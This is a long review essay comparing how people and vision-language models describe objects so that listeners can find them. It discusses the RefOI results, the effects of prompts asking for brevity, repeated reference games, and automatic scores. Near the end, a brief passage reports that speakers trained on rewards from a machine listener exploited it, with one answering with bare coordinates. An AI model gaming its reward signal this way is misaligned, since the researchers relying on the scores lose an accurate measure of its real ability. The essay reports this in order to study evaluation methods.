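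The plots for all 625 pictures don't show that people "predominantly" chose "left". The axis for "left" ends near 0.25, so people didn't choose it much more than a quarter of the time at any angle, which is the rate expected from picking one of the four options at random. The three attribute words together must have received about three quarters of the choices. Someone picking at random from only the true words would choose "left" about 31% of the time, because it is the only word that is true in every picture. People seem to have chosen it slightly less often than that.

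People may still have chosen "left" somewhat more often than "smaller", but the mostly dark human heatmap is weak evidence for this. In the row where the shapes are the same size, "smaller" is false, so "left" should be the more common choice in all five cells. It would then need to be more common in only eight of the other 20 cells to have a majority. People could therefore have preferred "smaller" in most of the cells where it was a sensible answer, and the heatmap would still be mostly dark.

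The result also depends on how far Ma and colleagues varied each property. The other shape was never more than twice the target's size. If it had been ten times as large, more people would probably have chosen "smaller". The researchers also did not match the steps for how easily people could see them, which Giles and colleagues did for colours and materials.

When several attributes would identify an object equally well, people don't seem to strongly prefer location. They often mention location when describing objects in photographs, but probably mainly because photographs often contain lookalikes and have more to search through than a display of two plainly different shapes.

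### The eggs Benedict

The best-known illustration of the difference makes it look larger. Ma and colleagues open their paper with a photograph of a breakfast. The human description is "Eggs benedict on the left", and one model description is "A small sandwich on slider". Two charts show how speakers might complete "The eggs benedict which is ..." with "round", "large", "left" or "yellow". In one chart, a single word has 95%, presumably people's choice of "left". In the other, the four words have 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%.

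A preference of 95% is far higher than the quarter or so that "left" received in the experiment with shapes. Ma and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the percentages, and three choices per picture could not have produced them, so the charts are better read as an illustration of the idea than as a measurement.

The example also isn't a clear case of several words working equally well. Eggs Benedict are usually round and partly yellow, so "round" and "yellow" would probably fit the other portion too. "Left" may be the only one of these words that identifies the target. If so, a speaker who chooses "yellow" is failing to identify the object rather than showing an unusual preference.

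### Choices and probabilities

People chose from a list, whereas the models assigned probabilities to words, which is a different kind of behaviour. The list also ruled out combinations such as "the small one on the left", which people often use to describe objects in photographs, so anyone who would naturally have mentioned both size and position had to drop one. We can't tell which words people would have produced without a list.

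A model's word probabilities also depend on how common each word is in its training text, which can make the model look less sensitive to visible differences than it is. Suppose there are only two words, and a visible difference triples the odds of one of them. If the words start out equally likely, that word's share rises from 50% to 75%. If it starts at 5%, its share rises only to about 14%. The picture has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but the second curve looks much flatter. Plotting the change in odds would have separated a model's general tendency to use a word from its response to the picture.

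"Square" poses a separate problem because it is also a noun. A model that continues "the" with "square" may go on to produce "the square one" or just "the square", and "the square" might refer to either shape if the corners are only slightly rounded. The probabilities also cover only the four listed words. LLaVA might have assigned "grey" a much higher probability than any of them, in which case the comparison is between answers it would rarely give.

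A flat curve can also hide an abrupt change in what a model writes, because many systems always output the most probable word. If "left" falls from 26% to 24% while "smaller" stays at 25%, the curve barely moves, but the model goes from always writing "left" to always writing "smaller". The human curves average over several people, so they can rise gradually even if each person switches abruptly from "left" to "smaller", as long as they switch at different sizes.

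Another possible cause is weak perception. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) tested whether models notice an odd colour, size or orientation in synthetic images. Molmo-7B scored 95.3 out of 100 for detecting an odd colour but only 69.3 for an odd size, and Molmo-72B scored 96.5 and 72.9. If LLaVA is also poor at seeing differences in size, this could flatten its curve for "smaller". Weak perception would explain "lighter" less convincingly, unless LLaVA also has trouble with shades of grey.

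Models do respond to visual prominence when they describe scenes. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) found them more sensitive than people to an object's size, to how central it was, and usually to how much it stood out in simple visual features. But that work concerns which objects matter to a description of a whole scene. A model might mention the largest object in a kitchen and still not use "larger" to distinguish it from another, even when that word would work well.

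The experiment also tested only LLaVA, a family of models that is now old. The three versions tested are too closely related to count as independent tests, and GPT-4o, the most successful speaker in RefOI, wasn't included. Later work on listeners suggests that the difficulty isn't confined to LLaVA. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, used colour patches and grids and found that interpreting colour descriptions in context was still a major challenge for leading models of the time. "The lighter one" is such a description, because a grey patch can be the lighter of one pair and the darker of another.

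### A big hammer and a small one

A simpler test is whether a model uses a word more when the listener needs it. McGee, Du and colleagues (2025) tried this with size words in *Multimodal Pragmatic Inference in Vision-Language Transformers*. They made 60 sets of pictures, each picture with one object in each corner. In some pictures, two objects of the same kind differed in size, such as a big hammer and a small one, so "the hammer" would be ambiguous. In others, all four objects were of different kinds, so "the hammer" was enough.

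McGee and colleagues first measured the surprisal of certain words in instructions such as "In the image, point to the big hammer" for two open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Surprisal is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the word, so each additional bit means the word is half as likely. If a model's probabilities reflect an assumption that speakers are informative without adding needless detail, surprisal should be higher for an ambiguous phrase or a superfluous size word. A positive number in the table means that it was higher.

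| Phrase that should be more surprising | Comparison | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the big hammer" when there is one hammer (noun measured) | same phrase with a big and a small hammer | +2.77 bits | +3.28 bits |
| "the hammer" when there are two | same phrase with one hammer | −2.50 bits | −3.76 bits |
| "the big cork" when there are two identical big corks | "the big hammer" with a big and a small hammer | +2.23 bits | +2.77 bits |
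| "big" when there is one hammer (adjective measured) | same word with a big and a small hammer | +0.60 bits | +0.29 bits |
| "the hammer" when there are two identical hammers | "the hammers" | +0.47 bits | −0.12 bits (not significant) |

In the second row, both models found the ambiguous "the hammer" less surprising than the clear one, apparently because they expected the text to mention whatever appeared most often in the picture. That expectation would also produce the large effect in the first row, where a difference of 2.77 bits makes a word nearly seven times less likely.

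The comparison between corks and hammers is fairer because there are two of each. Here both models did assign a lower probability to the ambiguous phrase. The number of objects also does not easily explain the results for "big" itself, since every picture in that comparison had two big objects and two small ones. So both models were somewhat sensitive to when a size word is useful, but this effect was weak, and the number of objects easily outweighed it.

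McGee and colleagues then asked models to complete the phrase "Look at the" with a description of the object in a given corner, so that a listener would know where to look. They counted the descriptions that contained a size or colour word. The two objects in a pair never differed in colour, so a colour word could not distinguish them.

| Model | Size word, pair present | Size word, no pair | Colour word, pair present | Colour word, no pair |
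|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.41% | 25.86% | 52.54% | 50.00% |
| LLaVA | 23.08% | 17.31% | 51.92% | 42.31% |
| InstructBLIP | 0% | 0% | not analysed | not analysed |

GPT-4o used size words far more often when they were needed, while its use of colour words hardly changed, so it was responding to the difference in size and not just describing everything in more detail. When neither word was needed, it added colour about twice as often as size. People also add colour more often than size.

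It still left out the size word in more than a third of the descriptions that might have needed one. Some of these may have been ambiguous, but others may have used a location such as "in the top left", which McGee and colleagues didn't count. They also didn't give the task to people, so we don't know how often a person would have mentioned size when describing the same pictures.

LLaVA's difference was not statistically significant. Its percentages correspond to 12 and 9 of 52 descriptions. With so few descriptions, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

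The gap between GPT-4o and LLaVA may also be partly due to the procedure. LLaVA and InstructBLIP often named the wrong object, so McGee and colleagues told them what the target was, for example a hammer, and the models may have copied the noun. The researchers also had these two models output the most probable word at every step, whereas GPT-4o sampled words at random in proportion to their probabilities. If a pair of hammers raises the probability of "big" from 10% to 15%, a model that samples will use "big" more often, but a model that always picks the most probable word still won't use it if another word has a probability of 40%.

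LLaVA's increase of 0.60 bits means that the presence of a pair made the size word about one and a half times as likely. In a choice among four equally likely words, that would raise one word's share from 25% to about 33%. Such an effect would produce a shallow curve rather than a flat one in the experiment with shapes.

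## Do models say too much, and does asking for brevity help?

GPT-4o's default descriptions of the taxi in the busy street, the biscuit and the cupcake are 64, 48 and 36 words long. The 15 human descriptions of the same three objects average 6.4 words. Ma and colleagues plotted the lengths for all of RefOI and found that people's descriptions were noticeably shorter than the models', even when the models were told to be brief. CogVLM-Grounding is an exception in the three printed examples, where it used only four or five words, but listeners rarely found the objects it described.

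Some of GPT-4o's words are plainly wasted. All three answers open with a phrase such as "The object in the red box is", which takes up about a seventh of the words and means nothing to a listener who can't see the box. The mentions of frosting and sprinkles are harder to judge, because they might help a listener narrow the search.

### Marking the unneeded words

Ma and colleagues counted a word as irrelevant if the judge who found the target didn't mark it as helpful. "Unneeded" is a better name, because a word such as "yellow" can be relevant to a cake even if it didn't help the judge find it.

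GPT-4o's rate of unneeded words under the default instruction was 89.81%, compared with 7.29% for people's written descriptions and 9.15% for their spoken ones. The judges can't have been very strict about small words, since "the" alone is a fifth of "the upper left yellow cake". A human rate below 10% means that they usually marked whole phrases.

The marking depends more on the judge when a description is long. If a description gives both a unique colour and a unique position, one judge may use the colour and leave the position unmarked, while another does the reverse. A colour word can also speed up a search without the judge noticing, which is one way redundancy helps human listeners. These uncertainties make it unwise to rank models that differ by two or three points, but they can't explain the difference between 7% and 90%.

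The rate also leaves out every description that failed, however long. This affects people and models differently, because the models' successes include a larger share of easy images. About 46% of GPT-4o's successful default descriptions were of the only object of its class in the image, compared with about a third of people's spoken ones. In those images the noun is enough, so nearly every other word is unneeded. The effect on the rate is probably small, though. If a 40-word description needed two words in an easy image and six in a hard one, the larger share of easy images would raise GPT-4o's rate by only about one percentage point.

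The next table shows what happened when the instructions asked for brevity. GLaMM is left out because it so often failed to describe anything.

| Model | Unneeded words, default | Unneeded words, brief | Found the target, default | Found the target, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.81% | 52.75% | 59.80% | 51.72% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 92.81% | 80.36% | 52.19% | 51.65% |
| LLaVA-34B | 92.90% | 56.11% | 46.53% | 36.77% |
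| LLaVA-13B | 91.85% | 49.65% | 46.40% | 32.53% |
| LLaVA-7B | 87.30% | 41.95% | 39.46% | 30.57% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | 92.97% | 72.87% | 45.12% | 45.79% |
| CogVLM-Grounding | 26.39% | 29.88% | 26.67% | 33.53% |

GPT-4o and the three LLaVA models cut their rates of unneeded words the most, by 37 to 45 points, but they also lost the most accuracy, 8 to 14 points. InternLM-XComposer2 and MiniCPM kept their accuracy but also kept most of their unneeded words. CogVLM-Grounding had few unneeded words to cut. Its accuracy rose under the brief instruction, mainly because listeners reported less often that no object matched the description.

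GPT-4o lost accuracy mostly in images with similar objects. Its accuracy fell from 48.14% to 37.36% in same-class images, but by less than three points in the others. So some of the words it dropped had helped distinguish similar objects.

Listeners clicked on the wrong place less often when descriptions were brief, a benefit that is not visible in the accuracy figures. They did so for 26.26% of LLaVA-13B's default descriptions, but only 10.30% of its brief ones. Reports of several matches more than doubled, from 26.20% to 56.63%. The results for LLaVA-34B changed in the same way. A short description has less room for false details, so it more often leaves the listener undecided instead of sending them to the wrong object. This may be an improvement if the listener can ask a question.

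### Four instructions for GPT-4o

Ma and colleagues tried two longer instructions on GPT-4o, both made by adding to the brief one. One added "Think step by step", a common way to make a model reason before it answers, and the other added an explanation of Grice's maxims from Wikipedia.

The last column of the table converts the percentage of unneeded words into a description length, which is easier to picture. The lengths are based on four useful words per successful description, a number chosen only for illustration.

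| Speaker and instruction | Found the target | Unneeded words | Clicked on the wrong place | Reported several matches | Length with four useful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 59.80% | 89.81% | 11.98% | 24.04% | 39 words |
| GPT-4o, brief | 51.72% | 52.75% | 10.97% | 31.52% | 8 words |
| GPT-4o, brief and step by step | 65.59% | 65.71% | 14.28% | 17.37% | 12 words |
| GPT-4o, brief and Grice's maxims | 63.50% | 62.40% | 14.08% | 19.80% | 11 words |
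| People, written | 89.29% | 7.29% | 7.68% | 2.36% | 4 words |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the two longer instructions traded brevity for accuracy. This is true relative to the brief instruction, which both longer instructions contain. But both gave more successes and fewer unneeded words than the default, under which GPT-4o tended to list features.

The added length also looks smaller in words than in percentages. In the illustration, going from 52.75% to 65.71% unneeded words means about three more words, and most listeners would accept that for 14 more points of accuracy. Going on to the default would add another 27 or 28 words and reduce accuracy.

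Step-by-step reasoning reduced ambiguity most, and reports of several matches fell by 14 points from the brief condition. But wrong clicks rose by about three points, perhaps because GPT-4o added distinguishing details that weren't true. The two-point difference in accuracy between reasoning and Grice's maxims could be due to chance.

With Grice's maxims added to the prompt, the share of unneeded words rose by almost ten points, even though the added text tells the model to avoid wordiness and not to give more information than necessary. The text also tells the model to be informative and avoid ambiguity, and those instructions may have had more effect on GPT-4o's output. Nobody tested the maxims separately, so we can't tell which of them caused the increase.

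### Why cutting is not enough

Dale and Reiter's definition explains why deleting words can't cure an ambiguous description. Suppose a set of properties $L$ fits both the target and a distractor. Every property in $L$ is then true of the distractor, so any smaller set taken from $L$ will fit it too. If GPT-4o's 36 words about the cupcake fit two cakes, no amount of trimming will make them fit only one. (Trimming can help when a detail is false, as the drop in LLaVA-13B's wrong clicks suggests.)

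To make a description both shorter and clearer, a speaker has to use different words. "The upper left yellow cake" is only five words long, but two of them, "upper" and "left", aren't in GPT-4o's description. People seem to pick just one or two details that separate the target from its neighbours, rather than start with a long list of features and shorten it.

People's descriptions can be both brief and successful. In RefOI's same-class images, listeners found the target from 88% of written human descriptions, even though these contained few unnecessary words.

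In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, one form of training cut descriptions from 15.4 words to 4.0, but the trained models also produced more ambiguous descriptions.

### Long descriptions and specific ones

Extra words can add detail or just padding, and a word count doesn't distinguish between them. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, tried to separate the two in descriptions of whole images. They call a description specific if it picks out its image from a large set of others. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair" because it is true of fewer pictures, while a roundabout way of saying "red chair" is longer but no more specific.

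They compared four descriptions of each of 5,000 photographs from COCO. One was a person's caption. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, wrote the other three: a wordy paraphrase of that caption, a composite of all five human captions for the photograph, and its own description.

Kapur and colleagues measured specificity with CLIPScore, an automatic score for how well a text matches an image. They scored each description against all 5,000 photographs and recorded the rank of the photograph it was written for. A rank of 1 means no other photograph scored higher.

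| Description | Average rank of the right photograph |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own description | 7.9 |
| Composite of five human captions | 12.2 |
| One human caption | 26.8 |
| Wordy paraphrase of that caption | 34.2 |

The composites and paraphrases are longer than the original captions, but only the composites are more specific. The paraphrases did slightly worse than the originals. Kapur and colleagues suspect that the model behind CLIPScore was trained on COCO's captions, which would favour the original wording.

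Longer human captions tended to be more specific, but GPT-4o-mini's longer descriptions were not reliably more specific than its shorter ones.

Thirty people also chose between pairs of descriptions, imagining that they couldn't see the image. They preferred composites to wordy paraphrases of similar length. However, the instructions had warned them that a long description may contain less information than a short one, and they might have tolerated padding more without that warning.

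Kapur and colleagues then asked GPT-4o-mini for shorter descriptions in different ways. "Be as concise as possible" made the descriptions shorter and slightly more specific, improving the average rank by about two places. A 200-character limit did worse, by about ten places after statistically adjusting for length. The researchers suggest that a model that chooses what to drop keeps the most distinctive details, whereas a fixed limit forces cruder cuts.

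However, GPT-4o-mini didn't cut much when asked to be concise. In one printed example, its description of a living room went from 118 words to 98 and kept nearly every piece of furniture. The version with the character limit has 37 words. Text with so much padding is easier to shorten without losing information, so this result doesn't conflict with GPT-4o's loss of accuracy in RefOI, where the brief instruction asked for the fewest words possible.

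The two tasks also have different distractors. Yellow sprinkles and green frosting leaves would help someone find the cupcake photograph among 4,999 others, most of which contain no cake, but wouldn't help them choose between two cakes on the same tray if both had these decorations. GPT-4o's cupcake description is therefore specific in Kapur and colleagues' sense but may still be ambiguous as a referring expression. Learning to write detailed captions gives a model plenty of practice at distinguishing photographs, but perhaps much less at distinguishing objects within the same photograph.

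### Describing the same basket again

When people refer to the same thing several times in a conversation, their descriptions usually get shorter each time. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) analyses an earlier set of spoken dialogues in which one person described pictures of baskets to another over four rounds. The speakers' average word count fell from 39.94 in the first round to 15.31 in the last. Once both partners know which basket is "the scary one", the speaker no longer needs to mention its handles or weave.

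Zeng and colleagues used their basket game, in which a director describes baskets to a matcher, to test whether GPT-5.2 would do the same. They had 32 pairs of people, 17 pairs with GPT-5.2 as director and a person as matcher, 22 with a person as director and GPT-5.2 as matcher, and 18 with two copies of GPT-5.2.

Pairs of people became more accurate while using about 75 fewer words in each successive round. One pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round. Pairs of GPT-5.2 used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds.

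| Round | Accuracy, two copies of GPT-5.2 | Words in the whole dialogue | Content words describing the baskets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 1,355 | 446 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 1,403 | 437 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 1,422 | 420 |
| 4 | 76.6% | 1,384 | 446 |

Even in the fourth round, the 446 content words averaged about 37 for each of the 12 baskets. Confirmations added to the total. Human matchers typed "got it", while GPT-5.2 as matcher tended to repeat the whole description.

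When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, it shortened its descriptions after the first round but kept changing the wording. This removed the main benefit of a shorter phrase, because the matcher can't recognise a label that is new each time.

These pairs used GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, to keep the replies quick. Zeng and colleagues also tried higher reasoning settings. At the highest, the number of content words describing the baskets fell from 663 in the first round to 327 in the last, and all 12 baskets were correct at the end. The full dialogue, however, never fell below 1,700 words in a round. They ran each setting at most twice, so this is only a hint that reasoning can help a model shorten its references.

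In a second study, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about pairs of models. Partners took turns describing and choosing tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes. Each of ten figures came up five times.

Pairs of people cut their messages from 20 words to 6, while their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56% correct to 99% by the fourth time through the figures, but their messages shortened only from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs did worst, ending at about 70% correct.

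People mostly described figures by analogy, such as calling one an ice skater, while GPT-5 mostly listed triangles and angles. A model classified 68% of the descriptions in human pairs as analogies, compared with 5% in GPT-5 pairs. Both partners can reuse an analogy as a name for the figure, whereas a list of shapes has no obvious short form.

Jones and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. It did so, and pairs of GPT-5 remained highly accurate. The models in this study therefore grew more accurate and could be brief when prompted, unlike those in the other study, which grew less accurate and stayed wordy.

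### A hint and an order

To explain the disagreement, the teams joined forces for a follow-up. Zeng and colleagues ran 40 sessions of the basket game, ten for each combination of two models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and two styles of prompt. Both partners were copies of the same model, and they played five rounds. The matcher chose from 18 baskets. (The text of the first basket study gives the number as 16, but its picture of the set shows 18 as well.)

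The "implicit" prompt, taken from the first basket study, instructed the director to be "concise but informative" and to favour short turns, but did not explain what that meant in a repeated game. The "explicit" prompt, adapted from Jones and colleagues, required descriptions to be "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE", with one or two words for a familiar basket. It also stated that the partner was waiting while messages arrived at half a second per character.

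| Model | Words per round, implicit | Reduction with the explicit prompt | Words per round, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,250.7 | 62.8% | about 465 |
| GPT-5.5 | 710.4 | 75.6% | about 173 |

With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 cut its descriptions of all 12 baskets from 58.8 words in the first round to 32.7 in the fifth, or from about five words per basket to fewer than three, and stayed highly accurate. GPT-5.2 also became brief, but its accuracy dropped to 92.5% in the last round, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign of a trade-off between brevity and accuracy. With the implicit prompt, both models kept giving full descriptions and routine confirmations.

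They conclude that the style of prompt explains why the earlier studies disagreed. The evidence for this is good for length but weaker for accuracy, because pairs of GPT-5.2 stayed highly accurate in the follow-up even with the implicit prompt, whereas they had dropped to 76.6% in the first study. Unlike the first study, the follow-up also let the models see the pictures from earlier rounds again. Losing those pictures may have caused much of the original decline.

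We can't attribute even the difference in length to the brevity instruction alone, because the two prompts also asked for different output formats and different kinds of reasoning, and the explicit one demanded a casual style. Zeng and colleagues point out that they didn't run the comparison that would settle this, in which only the brevity instruction changes.

### What this means for RefOI's brief condition

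RefOI's default and brief instructions test different abilities. The default is closer to what the people were told, and it is the fair test of whether a model infers how much to say. GPT-4o did badly on it. The basket games suggest that models from 2026 still have this weakness, although GPT-5.5 used 43% fewer words than GPT-5.2 under the same implicit prompt.

The brief condition tests whether a model can follow an instruction to be brief. The wording was quite forceful, with phrases such as "the fewest words" and "the shortest possible description", so weak wording doesn't explain GPT-4o's remaining rate of 52.75%. But that figure comes from one model and ten short instructions. None of them set a number of words, mentioned a waiting partner or explained how to check the other objects for a match, as the explicit basket prompt did. A newer model with a more detailed prompt could well come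 much closer to the human rate.

The first round of the basket game is the best indication of that, because the partners have no shared labels yet. GPT-5.5 used five words per basket, about as many as people used for RefOI's same-class images in Wright and Suhr's sample. However, its listener was another copy of GPT-5.5, which could ask questions and might interpret a clipped phrase the same way as the speaker, while RefOI's listeners were people who had one description and one click.

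Brevity has so far helped less with human partners. When Jones and colleagues paired people with a GPT-5 told to be brief, the messages were at least as short as those between two people. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the default prompt but well below that of human pairs. Even a slight gain is notable, because GPT-4o lost eight points in RefOI when told to be brief. The GPT-5 prompt also asked for analogies, which may be why its shorter descriptions worked better than its long ones.

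## Can the comparison be scored without human listeners?

RefOI's nine judges tested nearly 27,000 model descriptions, and few researchers can repeat that for every new model. There are three automatic substitutes. One counts the words that a description shares with human descriptions, another uses a trained model to measure similarity, and the third has a model try to locate the object from the description. Only the third tests whether the description is enough to find the object, and the models used so far are poor substitutes for human listeners.

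### Counting shared words

The best-known word count is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Bleu* (2002). Its simplest version, BLEU-1, takes the share of a description's words that also appear in a human reference text and multiplies it by a brevity penalty. If $c$ is the length of the description and $r$ the length of the reference, the penalty is

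$$\mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ \exp(1 - r/c) & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Papineni (2002) explained that without the brevity penalty, a translation program could get a perfect score by outputting a single correct word.

A listener may need only one word to identify an object. Ma and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "cookie" where the human reference is "largest cookie". If the plate holds one cookie and several muffins, "cookie" is enough.

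| Answer | Words that match | Brevity penalty | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest cookie | 2 of 2 | exp(1 − 2/2) = 1 | 1.00 |
| cookie | 1 of 1 | exp(1 − 2/1) = 0.37 | 0.37 |
| largest muffin | 1 of 2 | exp(1 − 2/2) = 1 | 0.50 |

"Cookie" is enough to find the target, but it loses 63% of its score for being one word short. "Largest muffin" scores higher, even though a listener would pick the wrong object. If the plate held six cookies, "cookie" would be ambiguous but still score 0.37, because the calculation doesn't use the picture.

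The brevity penalty probably had little effect on most of the RefOI scores, since the models usually wrote more than people did. Long descriptions lose points because most of their words can't match a short reference. If the reference has four words, at most four words of a 40-word description can match it, so BLEU-1 can't exceed 10%. GPT-4o scored 7.47 under the default instruction and 25.30 under the brief one, although people found the target less often from the brief descriptions.

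METEOR and CIDEr also count matching words. METEOR lowers the score when those words come in a different order, so "cookie in the front" loses points when the reference is "the front cookie". CIDEr gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. The table compares some of the automatic scores with the success of human listeners.

| Speaker and instruction | BLEU-1 | METEOR | CIDEr | BERTScore | CLIPScore | People found the target |
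|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 7.47 | 17.39 | 0.03 | 84.57 | 80.81 | 59.80% |
| GPT-4o, brief | 25.30 | 19.02 | 8.17 | 88.11 | 76.58 | 51.72% |
| GPT-4o, brief and step by step | 19.98 | 18.15 | 10.15 | 86.83 | 77.59 | 65.59% |
| CogVLM-Grounding, brief | 31.39 | 24.87 | 41.41 | 90.00 | 69.15 | 33.53% |
| GLaMM, default | 15.01 | 11.49 | 9.08 | 86.42 | 58.26 | 3.84% |
| People, spoken | 66.18 | 48.28 | 112.04 | 93.89 | 71.60 | 92.20% |

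CogVLM-Grounding scored higher than every other model on BLEU-1, METEOR and CIDEr, but listeners found only a third of its targets. Its short answers resemble human ones in length and vocabulary. For example, "a yellow taxi cab" shares most of its words with a good description of a yellow taxi. Under the default instruction, the three models with the highest BLEU-1 scores did worst with human listeners. GLaMM, which mostly failed to describe anything, had the second-highest BLEU-1 score.

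People's spoken descriptions scored far above any model's, but the same four annotators had also written the reference descriptions used for scoring. A fifth person who describes objects differently would probably score lower without being any less clear.

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) compared 15 systems and found no significant correlation between similar automatic scores and how well people performed with the descriptions. With 15 systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak one, though a weak correlation would be little use for ranking models.

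### Similarity from a trained model

BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings instead of requiring exact word matches, so "cab" can match "taxi". This fixes the problem of synonyms but not that of length. GLaMM's default answers got a higher BERTScore than GPT-4o's. BERTScore also gives too little weight to small differences in wording. "Largest cookie" and "cookie" are close in meaning, but only "largest cookie" tells a listener which of six cookies on a plate is meant.

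CLIPScore, which Kapur and colleagues used to rank photographs, needs no human reference. People's written descriptions scored 70.43, while the default descriptions of GPT-4o, InternLM-XComposer2, MiniCPM and the three LLaVA models all scored between 79 and 81. Although these six models' CLIPScores differed by less than two points, how often people found the target varied by 20 points.

A long list of true details can get a high CLIPScore, and the score doesn't drop when the details also fit a second object in the picture.

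### A model that looks for the object

A machine listener takes the description and the image and returns a box. Ma and colleagues used CogVLM-Grounding for this and counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered. A box of the right size therefore fails if it is a third of its width too far to the left. In the human test, a click anywhere on the object was enough.

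The machine listener found the target from only 64.56% of the spoken human descriptions, compared with 92.20% for human listeners. Like human listeners, it did best with human descriptions, second best with GPT-4o's and worst with GLaMM's. Its ranking of the other models was less reliable. For example, LLaVA-13B came fourth among the eight models with human listeners but seventh with the machine.

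Ma and colleagues report that the machine and human listeners agreed on 69.48% of the models' descriptions. That average includes GLaMM, for which agreement was above 93% because both listeners nearly always failed. Without GLaMM, the average is 66.05%.

The published figures also show how often the machine succeeded where people failed. If $p$ and $q$ are the two success rates and $a$ is the rate of agreement, both listeners succeeded on a share $(a + p + q - 1)/2$ of the descriptions. In the rest of the machine's successes, people failed. The fourth column gives the agreement expected if the two listeners' results were unrelated.

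| Descriptions | Machine found the target | Agreement with people | Agreement expected by chance | Machine's successes that failed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, spoken | 64.56% | 64.96% | 62% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, default | 41.29% | 62.00% | 48% | 24% |
| CogVLM-Grounding, brief | 38.80% | 68.53% | 54% | 47% |

For human descriptions, the machine's result barely predicts whether a person would succeed. This is partly unavoidable, because people rarely failed and some of their failures were probably slips. The last row is more worrying because people couldn't find the target in nearly half the cases where the machine succeeded with CogVLM-Grounding's brief descriptions.

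CogVLM-Grounding was both speaker and listener in that row, which may have helped its score. Only CogVLM-Grounding and GLaMM did better as speakers with the machine listener than with people. Under the brief instruction, GPT-4o led CogVLM-Grounding by 18 points with human listeners but by about one point with the machine listener.

### Credit for a lucky guess

Guessing is the likeliest reason for these false successes. Ma and colleagues print a case in which GPT-4o described the target as a single chocolate cookie with a crackled surface on a chequered cloth. The human judge reported several matches. The machine put its box on the right cookie, which people had described as the largest and the nearest to the camera. Ma and colleagues conclude that such listeners favour prominent objects, so an ambiguous description succeeds whenever the target happens to be the prominent one. (The same description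 got a BLEU-1 score of 15.79, which is exactly 3 matches out of 19. The three appear to be "chocolate", "cookie" and the full stop.)

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured guessing more directly in *Ref-Adv*. They replaced every description in the RefCOCO datasets with "the one" and asked two models to find the target. Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded 35% to 39% of the time, and InternVL-3-14B did about as well, so a speaker could score more than a third on these datasets without describing anything. Dong and colleagues suspect that the models had learned regularities from training data with the same source. On Ref-Adv, their own test, the rate was 21% to 23%. The equivalent figure for RefOI is unknown.

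Description length also affects some machine listeners. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* reports that CogVLM-Grounding's success rate becomes extremely low as descriptions get longer, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's holds up. Wright and Suhr suspect that CogVLM-Grounding learned mainly from short human phrases. If so, some of GPT-4o's long descriptions in RefOI failed with the machine listener only because of their length.

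Using Qwen2.5-VL-7B in place of human listeners changes the result, however. In RefOI's same-class images, it found the target from 92.90% of human descriptions and 33.20% of untrained Molmo's, a gap of 60 points. With human listeners, the gap was 22 points. The two tests used different criteria, and people judged only a sample of the images, but neither difference seems likely to nearly triple the gap. CogVLM-Grounding made the gap between people and GPT-4o look smaller than it was, so the error can go in either direction. Speakers trained on rewards from a machine listener can also easily exploit it, and one of Wright and Suhr's speakers occasionally answered with only coordinates.

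### Do newer models make better listeners?

Several recent models score above 90% on RefCOCO, an older test with very short descriptions. Dong and colleagues built Ref-Adv as a harder test. Every target has at least two distractors of its own class, and at least one of these fits part of the description. GPT-4o drafted many of the descriptions, and people wrote others. Three annotators all had to agree that a description was correct and unambiguous, and only 18.7% of GPT-4o's drafts passed.

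| Listener on Ref-Adv, reasoning first where possible | Found the target |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with numbered marks on the objects | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.3% |
| CogVLM-Grounding (no reasoning) | 51.5% |

GPT-4o's lead may come partly from the numbered marks, which meant it didn't have to draw a box, and from having helped write the test. On a public subset of 1,142 descriptions, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 68.0% overall and 56.6% when there were seven or more distractors. A version with 27 billion parameters, a fifteenth of the size, scored 67.3%, so size alone no longer helps much. Reasoning helps more, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rose from 41.9% to 57.6% in its "thinking" version.

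Dong and colleagues also deleted one detail from each description. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success on Ref-Adv fell from 58.3% to 51.9%, which they note was a larger drop than on RefCOCO. But if every detail had been necessary, as they intended, the shortened descriptions would all have been ambiguous, and a model that relied on the missing details should have lost much more than six points. Either many details were superfluous or the model was often right without using them. In the second case, using the model as the listener would give speakers credit even when they left out necessary details.

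A high RefCOCO score is a poor reason to choose a model as the listener. *ReferFlow* reports results for two models with 4 billion parameters each, Youtu-VL and Qwen3.5. Youtu-VL scored higher on RefCOCO, 93.2 to 90.1, but clearly lower on the newer Ref-Adv, 48.5 to 59.3.

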